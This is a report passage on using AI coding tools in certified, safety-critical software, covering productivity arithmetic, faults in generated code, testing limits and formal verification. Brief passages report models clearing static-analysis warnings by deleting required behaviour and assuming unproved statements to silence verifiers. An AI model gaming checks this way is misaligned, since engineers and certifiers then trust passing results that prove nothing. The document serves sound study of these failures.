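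### Amdahl's law in a certified project

A simpler calculation makes the same point for a single project. Amdahl's law comes from computer design and gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a job. If coding takes a share c of the total effort and becomes k times faster, the overall gain is:

1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours: 20 for coding, 50 for verification, and 30 for requirements, design, records and certification documents. These shares are illustrative, not measured. If AI makes coding five times faster, those 20 hours become 4 and the project takes 84 hours, an overall speedup of 100/84, or about 1.19 times.

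| Illustrative case | Coding | Verification | Everything else | Total hours | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Coding five times faster | 4 | 50 | 30 | 84 | 1.19 |
| The same, with a fifth more verification | 4 | 60 | 30 | 94 | 1.06 |
| Coding five times faster, a fifth less verification | 4 | 40 | 30 | 74 | 1.35 |
| The same, with a fifth less of everything else | 4 | 40 | 24 | 68 | 1.47 |

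Even if coding took no time, development would be only 1.25 times faster overall. If coding became five times faster, a 32% increase in verification time would cancel the saving.

AI tools could plausibly increase the amount of verification needed. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, found one source of extra code in C functions for cars: the models kept adding checks for missing data, even where human authors tend to leave them out because another part of the program already guarantees that the data is there. The coverage rule for Level B aviation software applies to such checks too, and testers may have no way to trigger a check for something that can't happen. Someone then has to explain the gap in coverage or remove the check.

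Amdahl's law assumes that extra code can't make up for missing work elsewhere. METR (2026) relaxed that assumption in a July analysis of AI researchers. With β as the share of time spent on coding, g as the speed-up in coding and σ as a measure of how easily code can replace other work, its formula for the overall gain is:

(β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. In the example, the gain from coding five times faster rises from 1.19 to about 1.38 as σ approaches 1. σ might be near 1 for a researcher who can run many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about one. It should be close to 0 for a certified project, because DO-178C gives no credit for writing a second version of a function instead of testing the first.

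The law also applies to effort, not calendar time. A team that saves 16 hours of coding will not deliver sooner if the product is waiting for a test rig or for the authority's reply.

### Where larger savings could come from

Verification takes so much of the example project that cutting it by about a third would save as many hours as making coding five times faster. AI tools can already draft tests, propose links between requirements and code, and fill in certification documents. A certified project has far more of this work than a typical web project. This is the best argument that safety-critical teams could eventually gain more from AI than other teams.

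How much time an AI tool saves depends on how long its drafts take to check. Suppose an engineer needs three hours to write a set of tests for an engine-speed limit and one hour to review a set that someone else wrote. If a model drafts the tests in minutes and she reviews them, she saves about two hours. If she doesn't trust the draft and has to work out every expected result herself, she may save almost nothing. Skipping the review would save the remaining hour, but the tool would then need qualification.

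Traceability records raise a similar problem. An agent could record which requirement each function meets as it writes the code, a task that people find tedious and easy to put off. But if it links the requirement for an upper speed limit to a test that covers only the lower limit, the record looks complete, and an engineer has to open the test to see the mistake.

Companies can also move people to the slow stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to run smaller teams and put the freed resources into the end of the process. In a certified project, a programmer with spare time could review a colleague's code, though independence rules would keep her from signing off her own. She may also need training in requirements-based testing before she can help much.

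### Evidence from regulated projects

No study found so far has measured the hours that AI saved on a regulated project. The closest is a two-week pilot in which nine developers at AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier, used an AI assistant on production software. The assistant's tools could generate code, edit it and check it against rules based on car-industry standards. Zinovyeva and colleagues, who work for AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services, asked the developers to rate how much their productivity improved on a seven-point scale, and the average rating was 4.67.

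That is mildly encouraging, but the researchers did not time the developers' work, and they did not record whether the generated code went into the product or how much editing it needed. The developers were volunteers. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely, so the average may not describe many of them well. Six of the eight who answered a question about configurations preferred the ones that ran without extra training on company code. Those were often faster too. Some responded in 15 to 29 seconds, while the specially trained models took around a minute and a half, a delay that adds up when a developer revises a function repeatedly.

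Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, used language models to develop an adaptive cruise control system, with static checks, tests and simulation built into the process. In their abstract, they claim compliance with safety requirements but do not say whether the process saved time.

Results from other kinds of software apply only partly to safety-critical work. The developers in METR's first trial resembled a team building certified software in some ways, since they knew large, old code bases well and their projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues suspect that this familiarity and unwritten knowledge the AI lacked contributed to the slowdown. Later models are much more capable, though, and none of these open-source tasks required a coverage analysis or a certification file. The 30% rise in releases is even harder to apply, because an aircraft maker may need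 months of evidence for a release, while an open-source developer can publish one in an afternoon. Demirer and colleagues also did not study software that companies build for internal use.

I think a large speed-up in coding alone would produce a small gain in a certified project, and that nobody yet knows how much time AI can save on the rest of the work. A company could find out by randomly assigning comparable changes to teams with and without AI and logging every hour, including reviewers' hours, from the requirement to the accepted evidence.

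## Faults in AI-written code and what tests and static analysis catch

AI-written code may break coding rules, call functions that don't exist or don't work the way the code requires, mishandle time or units, or correctly solve the wrong problem. These faults are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to catch. A tool can find most broken rules in seconds, while code that solves the wrong problem can pass every automatic check. Researchers have mostly measured the faults that are easy to count.

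### Broken coding rules

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, gave five chat assistants the same request for a C++ program that implemented popular checksum algorithms and fully complied with MISRA C++. A checksum is a short number computed from a message so that the receiver can tell whether the data arrived intact. He checked each program against the 2008 edition of the rules with PC-lint Plus, a commercial static analyser. DeepSeek-V3's program had 13 violations, GPT-4o's 18, Microsoft Copilot's 25, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 32 and Meta AI's 67. No program was longer than 69 lines, and DeepSeek's did not compile.

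The totals are a poor measure of danger. Twelve of GPT-4o's 18 violations came from one line of sample data for a test. Only one violation of a required rule was in the checksum code, and the model corrected it when Umer pointed it out. He also ran the prompt only once per model, so the ranking could easily change on a second try. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

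Öztop (2026) ran a similar test in December 2025, checking C code against the MISRA C:2012 rules for *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a student report from Middle East Technical University. Six assistants each did two tasks three times, which gave 36 files. The first task was another checksum, and the assistants' averages ranged from 0.3 to 2.3 violations per file. The second was COBS, which removes zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark its end. This task requires careful work with pointers and buffers, and the averages rose to between 1.0 and 15.4.

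On COBS, Claude had the fewest violations, but only one of its three programs worked. All three of GPT-5.2's programs worked, with an average of 5.3 violations, partly because it also wrote a decoder that nobody had requested. Just over half of the COBS violations were for functions with more than one exit, which breaks an advisory rule and is often harmless. Three violations were far more serious because they involved pointer arithmetic that could reach outside valid memory. Three runs per model are again too few for a ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro now have successors. It is unclear which Claude model Öztop tested, because the report's label, "Claude 5.5 Sonnet", can't be right for December 2025.

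### The AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services study

Unlike those two tests, the October 2026 study behind the AUMOVIO pilot, by Zinovyeva and colleagues, used real product code. The researchers collected more than 6,000 C and C++ functions from AUMOVIO's production software and held back 822 (574 in C and 248 in C++) for testing. For each test function, they gave a model the name and inputs, the documentation, the linked requirements and the company's rules, and had it write the body. They then compared the result with the code AUMOVIO's engineers had written before the assistant existed.

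The checkers were regular expressions, which search text for patterns. They can detect that a function uses a pointer without first testing whether it is null, but they can't follow a value from one function to another. The table gives the average number of violations per function.

| Author of the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
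| Qwen3-32B, instructions only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on company code | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| The same, with near-duplicates removed from the training code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, every model scored better than the engineers whose code already runs in vehicles on the road, but Zinovyeva and colleagues reject the conclusion that the models write safer code. The models tend to add checks that engineers leave out as redundant. The pattern matchers count any missing check as a violation, so these additions can improve a model's score without making the code any safer. The extra branches also take up memory and make the function's worst-case execution time harder to determine.

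The C++ results support this explanation. The C++ rules depend more on the company's own conventions, and the engineers had the fewest coding violations in that language. The comparison was also uneven because the models had the scoring rules in their instructions. The researchers did not compile the generated functions or test whether they met their requirements, so the table can't show which code works better. All three models now have successors.

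In the two-week pilot, Zinovyeva and colleagues let the nine developers run the verify tool directly. Coding agents usually decide when to run a check, but a model is a poor judge of whether its own code needs scrutiny.

When surveyed about which tool they used most, the developers gave the verify tool four of ten selections and the tools that generate and edit code three each. Nobody logged actual use. More tellingly, developers also ran the verify tool on code they had written themselves. Only one of the nine said that the assistant's code always conformed to the rules. Five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never, so they didn't fully trust the assistant despite its good scores.

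### Invented interfaces

AI-written code may call `read_shaft_speed()` when the project's function is named `GetEngineRpm()`. Such mistakes are common but usually easy to catch, because the compiler or linker rejects a name that doesn't exist. One of Öztop's Gemini programs failed to compile because it used the type `bool` without including the file that defines it. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a 2025 automotive case study in which Pavel and others found many syntax errors and interface conflicts in code from variants of GPT-4, which OpenAI replaced long ago.

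*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) tested models on 212 real changes to open-source projects. The faults included undeclared names and patches that passed the project's tests but were still wrong. Static analysis found 159 issues in GPT-4o's code, 160% more than in the human-written changes. Of these, 40% were unsafe type conversions, including an attempt to store a pointer in a single character. Qwen3-Coder's code had 13% fewer issues than the human-written changes, but 44 of its changes were empty or incomplete, and static analysis cannot find faults in missing code.

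An AI model's mistake about how a real function behaves is more dangerous than a call to a function that doesn't exist. Suppose `GetCoolantTemp()` returns tenths of a degree, or −1 if the sensor fails. Code that treats 950 as 950 degrees, or −1 as a very cold engine, still compiles, because the compiler checks that the result is a whole number but not what it represents.

### Timing and units

Time units cause similar errors. If a controller's clock counts in ticks of 10 milliseconds, `wait(50)` lasts half a second. A programmer or model that writes `wait(50)` for a 50-millisecond delay makes the delay ten times too long.

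Other timing faults appear only when two events coincide. A 16-bit processor reads a 32-bit counter in two steps, one for each half. If an interrupt updates the counter between the steps, the program combines one half of the old value with the other half of the new one. If the counter was going from 65,535 to 65,536, the result could be 0 or 131,071. A unit test that calls the function on its own will never trigger this fault, and it might appear on the real hardware only once in several weeks.

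No published study seems to have measured how often AI-written embedded code contains faults of this kind. The nearest evidence is a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, reported in Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. Technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's at review, but the survey attributes almost twice as many critical problems in operation to AI-written code as to peer-reviewed human code. Concurrency and unusual inputs were among the weak spots. The "almost twice" figure deserves little weight because it comes from managers' answers about ordinary software, and New Relic benefits if companies worry about what happens after release.

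### Correct code for the wrong problem

An infusion pump has this requirement: "The pump shall deliver no more than 10 ml in any one-hour period." A model might write the following function, in which `minute` counts the minutes since the pump started.

```c
bool allow_dose(uint32_t minute, uint32_t dose_ml)
{
    static uint32_t hour = 0U;
    static uint32_t given_ml = 0U;
    bool ok = false;

    if ((minute / 60U) != hour)          /* a new hour has begun */
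    {
        hour = minute / 60U;
        given_ml = 0U;
    }
    if (dose_ml <= (10U - given_ml))     /* still within 10 ml */
    {
        given_ml += dose_ml;
        ok = true;
    }
    return ok;
}
```

Three tests seem to cover it. At minute 5 the patient requests 6 ml, and the pump should allow it. At minute 20 the patient requests another 5 ml, which would bring the total to 11 ml, so the pump should refuse. At minute 70 the first dose is more than an hour old, so the pump should allow 5 ml. The function passes all three. The tests also make each decision evaluate to both true and false. Because each decision contains a single condition, this satisfies even the coverage rule for Level A aviation software. A static analyser would find no overflow, bad pointer or unset variable.

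The function resets its count at minute 60, 120 and so on. A patient who receives 10 ml at minute 58 can therefore receive another 10 ml at minute 61, which is twice the hourly limit within three minutes. The requirement limits the dose in any 60-minute period, but the code limits it only within each clock hour, a mistake that human programmers also make.

### Security tests of generated code

Security researchers have good data on a related kind of fault, where code does what the user asked but has a vulnerability that ordinary tests don't show. These faults only partly overlap with safety faults, because an attacker must usually trigger them on purpose. However, a corrupted sensor message can trigger some of them by accident, such as an out-of-bounds write in memory.

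Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages, removed the code around each and asked six coding agents to write it again. The instructions described only what the code should do. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25%.

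On the C tasks, 30% of attempts met both conditions. The agents did best on memory errors (34%), where the fix is a local check that careful programmers add anyway. They almost never succeeded when the fix depended on an unwritten policy, such as which data a reply may reveal. Adding a sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 25% to 46%, but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only one percentage point. This is encouraging for certified projects, which document far more of their requirements.

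Wu and colleagues preferred difficult vulnerabilities, so these rates don't describe average code. Several of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They tested one of these models and also used it to help write the test, though the model ranked in the middle.

Newer models are better at writing working, secure code, but the improvement is uneven. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, generated 380,800 programs with 32 models from three successive generations and ran an attack against each one. In every model family, the newest generation wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the first generation did. Among the latest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 27 of the 32 models, the rate of vulnerable code was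 highest in C.

Some newer models produced faults that earlier versions had mostly avoided. GPT-4o never read outside an array in any working sample, but OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no integer overflow, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models. Both faults matter in embedded C, and a team that changes models can't assume its earlier test results still apply.

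Tests by Veracode, which sells security testing, are less encouraging. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, almost unchanged over four rounds of testing. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of eleven new models scored between 50% and 53%. The flat average doesn't necessarily contradict the improvement that Santos de Moura and colleagues found, because the best models can improve while the average over many models stays the same.

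### What static analysis can show

A simple static analyser matches patterns. A more capable one also tracks which values each variable can take, and can warn that a divisor might be zero on a path no tester has tried. It covers all of the code and gives the same answer each time. An analyser can also establish that some classes of error are absent, which is close to formal proof.

A static analyser's results depend on its rules. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that analysers flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark. In another, which was built from analyser warnings, they missed between 6% and 20%. In an older experiment described by Santos de Moura and colleagues, researchers checked each sample of GitHub Copilot's code for one weakness. The analyser CodeQL found it in 18% of the samples, and people reading the code found it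 in 74%. So when an analyser reports no errors, that is good evidence about the errors it can detect but almost no evidence about the rest. No rule could have flagged the pump function, because resetting a counter every 60 minutes is right in some programs.

Agents often receive the analyser's warnings and revise their code until the warnings stop. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) used this method to cut the rate of security defects in CodeLlama 7B's C code from 49% to 19%. However, CodeLlama 7B is small and long out of date, and CodeQL supplied both the feedback and part of the score. Revising code this way can also break it. In *Static Analysis Guidance*, models often cleared a warning by removing the flagged behaviour, even when the task needed that behaviour and the instructions gave the task priority.

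### What unit tests and coverage can show

A unit test calls one function with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. Because it runs the code, it can reveal a wrong result that no static analyser would flag. But it shows only that the code gives the expected result for those inputs, and someone has to decide what that result should be.

Low coverage is a clear warning, since no test can find a fault in a line that never runs, but high coverage is weaker evidence that the tests will find faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found a moderate, sometimes strong, correlation between coverage and bug detection when the model had written the tests from correct code. In practice, nobody knows beforehand whether the code is correct. Coverage also can't show what is missing from the code. The pump function has no record of when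 each dose was given, so no coverage tool can report that the tests never used such a record.

### How long a team would have to test

Even perfect tests run into a limit of arithmetic. Suppose that a program in normal use fails at an average rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−pT). A team that has seen no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p only if a program with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test:

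e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

To show by testing that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, the team must run it for 30,000 hours without a failure, which about forty test rigs could do in a month. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, so the team would need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand rigs running day and night would take 340 years. If the program fails once and the team repairs it, the repaired program is, strictly speaking, a new one, and the count starts again. Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, made this argument in the early 1990s.

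AI tools can write thousands of tests overnight, but this changes little because the formula is based on hours of realistic operation, and a thousand variations on a dose at minute 20 add almost none. Simulation can run faster than real time, but its results then depend on how well the simulator imitates the patient or the weather. Confidence at the highest levels has to come partly from other sources, such as the design, the reviews and the separation between the people who write the code and those who check it.

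### When one model writes the code and the tests

That separation disappears if one model writes both the pump function and its tests. A model that interprets "any one-hour period" as a clock hour will probably test doses at minutes 5, 20 and 70, because those seem to exercise the rule. That interpretation would not lead it to test doses at minutes 58 and 61, which are less than an hour apart but fall in different clock hours.

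A language model also generates each word from the text it already has, so faulty code in that text influences the tests it writes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models on standard programming exercises. They selected programs with subtle faults that the models had written, then had the models write tests. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14%, and asking the model to reason step by step did not help. All five models were small or older, so the newest ones may do better. Even 25% is low, though the researchers had excluded the easy faults.

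When models are given buggy code, some of the tests they write treat the bug as correct behaviour. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that an average of 3.84% of tests did this, while 2.98% exposed the bug. If an engineer later fixes the bug, the tests that treat it as correct will fail, and the engineer may conclude that the fix was wrong.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models passed tests whose inputs and expected results they had written themselves up to 40% more often than the reference tests. When the models chose only the inputs and a correct program supplied the expected results, the difference was at most 5%. The models' expected results therefore seem to be a bigger problem than their choice of inputs. The self-written tests still caught some errors, so a team has reason to run them, but not to count them as independent evidence.

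### Separate authors can make the same mistake

Using a different person or model does not guarantee independent failures. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote the same missile-defence program from one specification, without talking to each other. The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to shared readings of ambiguous passages, common design strategies and similar reasoning.

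Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. These shared failures occurred across vendors and languages, and many came from ambiguous or especially hard parts of the specification.

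The researchers also had the programs vote in groups of three. On average, a single program failed 387 times in a million inputs and a group failed 131 times, about a third as often. Roughly two thirds of the groups had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs. (With a failure rate of 0.000387, the chance that at least two of three fail together is about 3 × 0.000387², or 0.45 in a million.) Voting was still useful in practice, but the programs' shared mistakes removed nearly all of its theoretical benefit. Even for a group with no failures, the test shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, by the same 3/p rule.

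Security tests also show different models making the same mistake. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, for almost every model they examined, most of the working code for writing a log let an attacker forge entries because the models had left out the same step.

### Reducing the overlap

Defenders of AI tools can reasonably reply that partial independence is still worth having and that teams can increase it. Models succeed on different tasks. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the best of six agents wrote secure, working code for 113 of the 450 tasks, while at least one of the six did so for 198. Wu and colleagues conclude that having a second model review the first model's code would catch more faults. This seems likely, although they measured how well the models write code, not how well they review it. No agent succeeded on the other 252 tasks, so all six could still agree on a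 vulnerable program.

The order of work also matters and is easy to change. A team can write the tests before the code, or have a model that never sees the code write them. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, this accounted for the difference between 14% and 25%.

Conventional tools such as compilers and analysers also provide an independent check, because their behaviour does not come from the model's training text. For this reason, Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend keeping the checker separate from the generator.

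People can contribute most by stating what must always be true. For the pump, an engineer could write one rule, that the doses in any 60 consecutive minutes never add up to more than 10 ml, and have a program test it against millions of random sequences of requests. Nobody has to work out the expected result of each sequence, and the fault at minutes 58 and 61 would appear almost at once. This works only if a person who understands the treatment writes the rule, because a model that had read the original sentence as meaning a clock hour could repeat that misreading in the rule. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that deriving expected results from a written description improved fault detection, but people still had to put considerable effort into checking those results.

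Human-written requirements also don't help if they are unclear, as the shared failures in both versions of the Knight and Leveson experiment show. For example, several models from different companies may all interpret "any one-hour period" as a clock hour. Changing it to "any 60 consecutive minutes, whenever they begin" is quick and removes the ambiguity for every later author and tester.

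## Formal proof of AI-written code

A formal proof is a machine-checked mathematical demonstration that code meets a written specification. It requires the specification, the code, the proof, and a program that accepts or rejects the proof. A proof that the pump's code enforces the hourly limit covers every possible sequence of dose requests, whereas testing with millions of random requests leaves out nearly all of them.

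### A small proof

A specification usually has a precondition, which must be true when a function starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. The function below is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It clamps a value to a range, as the elevator limiter must do above 300 knots, with `lo` at −10 degrees and `hi` at 10.

```dafny
method Clamp(x: int, lo: int, hi: int) returns (r: int)
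  requires lo <= hi            // precondition
  ensures lo <= r <= hi        // postcondition
{
  if x < lo { r := lo; }
  else if x > hi { r := hi; }
  else { r := x; }
}
```

The proof has three cases. If `x` is below `lo`, the function returns `lo`, which is in the range because the precondition guarantees that `lo` is no greater than `hi`. If `x` is above `hi`, the function returns `hi`, which is in the range for the same reason. Otherwise the function returns `x`, which is already in the range because both comparisons failed. Without the precondition, a caller could set `lo` to 10 and `hi` to 5, and no return value would be in the range.

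Dafny proves something this simple by itself. It translates the code and the specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Harder functions need hints from the author, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. In proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), the author guides the proof with a script, and a small program called the kernel checks the resulting steps.

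The specification above has a serious hole. Someone could replace the whole body with `r := lo;` and Dafny would still accept it, because `lo` is always in the range. The elevator would then stay at −10 degrees whatever the pilot did. Three more postconditions close the hole:

```dafny
  ensures x < lo ==> r == lo
  ensures x > hi ==> r == hi
  ensures lo <= x <= hi ==> r == x
```

Each input now has exactly one permitted output, and Dafny rejects the faulty version.

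### Why the proof's author need not be trusted

A language model can invent a proof step as easily as a function name. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this hardly matters, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. An invented step wastes computing time but doesn't let a fault through.

A proof checker can verify a formal proof regardless of who or what wrote it, which it cannot do for an AI reviewer's report of "no discrepancies". The checker is also a fixed program with a well-defined function, so a team could qualify it far more easily than a language model.

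Most verifiers let an author assume a statement without proving it, and a model told to get rid of the verifier's errors may do this. A team therefore has to search every proof for such assumptions.

### What people still have to trust

Even with a sound proof, a team relies on several things that the proof takes for granted:

- The specification. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that a formal proof establishes what its authors stated, which may not be what they meant.
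- The checker. Lean's kernel is small, and slides from Lean (2026) list independent versions in other programming languages, so a bug in one may show up as a disagreement. Dafny depends on a much larger body of unproved software.
- The compiler and the runtime, which is the supporting code that runs alongside the program.
- The hardware. Radiation can flip a bit in memory whatever anyone has proved about the code.
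- The environment. The clamp proof assumes that every caller supplies the limits in the right order, and nothing in it stops a caller from passing radians.

The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, shows how far a team can shorten this list. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes one proof that the C code implements the specification and another that the compiled program matches the C code, so the developers don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the boot code, a little assembly code and the processor, and the proofs cover only systems that use a single processor core.

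Faults turn up in the parts that proofs leave out. A general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing the result with 105 million malformed or random inputs. These exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime and a crash in an unverified archive parser, but no memory faults in the verified code. The seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues that a recent release fixed, in code outside the scope of the proofs.

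The main zlib theorem is also weaker than it looks, because a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it. The AI's version had to pass zlib's test suite as well, which tested some behavior that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Benchmarks for verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked off-the-shelf models for code that provably met them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. On the narrower task of pure Dafny verification, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

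*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) introduces CoCo-Prover, which chooses which unproved goals to work on and how much to spend on each. It had the best score on all five of its Lean benchmarks, reaching up to 100% on two, and cost up to 30.9% less than the strongest rival. Two of the five benchmarks use whole code repositories, where proofs depend on one another.

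Scores are much lower when a model has to produce a complete verified program. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, a set of programming problems in Rust, GPT-5.5 succeeded 5.5% of the time. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report 7.8% for their own seven-agent system, which had a different budget for attempts and repairs. The comparison with the Lean benchmarks is rough because the problems differ, but proving a stated theorem now looks like the easier part of the job.

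Vempaty and colleagues also examined what "verified" meant in an existing method. They used a published prompt to have Claude Opus 4.7 generate Dafny programs for three sets of programming exercises, then checked whether the programs that Dafny accepted had postconditions.

| Exercises | Programs Dafny accepted | Of these, with any postcondition | Of these, with a postcondition that refers to the separate specification |
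|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs included no guarantee about their results. Dafny checked basics, such as whether the program terminates, and assumed the example results in the prompt were correct. The second-to-last column already shows a serious problem. The last column is a harsh measure, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

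Their own system requires every program to refer to its specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. Poor specifications are the most likely cause, though some failures may have other causes. VeriContest includes a useful check for poor specifications, which tests whether the postcondition accepts outputs already known to be wrong. For the clamp, an engineer could try an input of 3 with an output of −10. The original postcondition accepts this pair, but the stronger ones reject it.

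### Large proofs written with AI

AI has also written long proofs outside benchmarks. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of the CertiRocq compiler, which took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. A comparable proof had taken the same researcher several months by hand. Ilya Sergey used Claude on a 39,000-line Lean proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. According to Lean, he finished in 27 working days and estimated it would have taken five to six months without AI. He had to supply the new proof strategies himself. Each comparison rests on one expert's experience, and developers have previously misjudged how much time AI saved them.

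*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an example closer to safety-critical work. An automated workflow analysed three existing code bases, wrote specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human labour. In the process it found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Many of the theorems could be trivial, so their number is weak evidence of the workflow's value, but finding the bugs was useful regardless.

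Most AI-written software still has no formal proof of correctness. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks. It could compile Linux, but nobody had proved it correct.

### FORGE

Few makers of safety-critical systems write in Dafny or Lean. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE to let a model write ordinary Java and have established tools check it. The process has seven phases:

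1. The team prepares numbered requirements and a description of the system.
2. Claude writes the Java in stages, from the overall structure down to the control logic. It has to avoid constructs that the later phases can't translate. Automatic checks then compile the code and look for requirements with no matching code.
3. A parser turns the Java into a structured model of the program.
4. A transformation extracts a state machine, which shows the controller's modes and the conditions for moving between them.
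5. Templates generate three formal versions, one for each verifier.
6. Dafny checks each transition against its preconditions and postconditions. FDR4 searches the state machine for deadlocks, where the controller can do nothing more, and for endless internal loops. Isabelle proves the absence of deadlock in a different way, along with facts that must always hold. A final audit rejects proofs that succeeded only because there was nothing to prove.
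7. FORGE turns each failure into a correction linked to specific lines of Java, and Claude tries again.

Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The systems had 23 to 81 requirements and 221 to 618 lines of Java. With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds.

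None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed, but this result is weaker than it sounds because all ten programs for the ground robot used a name that clashed with a reserved word, and all ten for the chemical robot failed to compile. A second experiment is more convincing. In 15 further runs, Claude was given the compiler's errors but not the verifiers' results, and every run ended with code that failed at least one verifier. The code failed only Dafny's check in six of those runs and only Isabelle's in two.

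Isabelle rejected some harmless behaviour. For example, it rejected one version of the chemical robot because its final mode had no exit, although the Java code behaved acceptably.

A more important limitation is that FORGE generates the Dafny conditions from the Java itself. If a requirement set a safe distance of 20 metres and Claude wrote 2 in the code, the condition would presumably also contain 2, and the proof would succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements check finds missing code but not incorrect code.

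The researchers offer the results as evidence for an engineer to review and do not claim certification. Certification would require process evidence, validated requirements, independence and qualified tools, among other things, and nobody has yet shown that FORGE's transformations preserve the meaning of the Java code. The trials covered only Java, one family of models and event-driven controllers.

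### How DO-333 lets proof replace tests

Aviation has had rules for using proof as evidence since December 2011. DO-333, the Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C, allows an applicant to meet some verification objectives by formal analysis instead of review or testing. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, which means it never reports a property as true when it could be false. The applicant must also justify every assumption.

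For the clamp, the four postconditions could serve as the low-level requirements, and the proof could replace the tests at −11, −10, 10 and 11 degrees. Without those tests, the team cannot measure coverage, so under DO-333 it has to show instead that the analysis covers every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or extra functions. The first version of the clamp specification should fail on completeness, because it leaves the output undetermined for almost every input.

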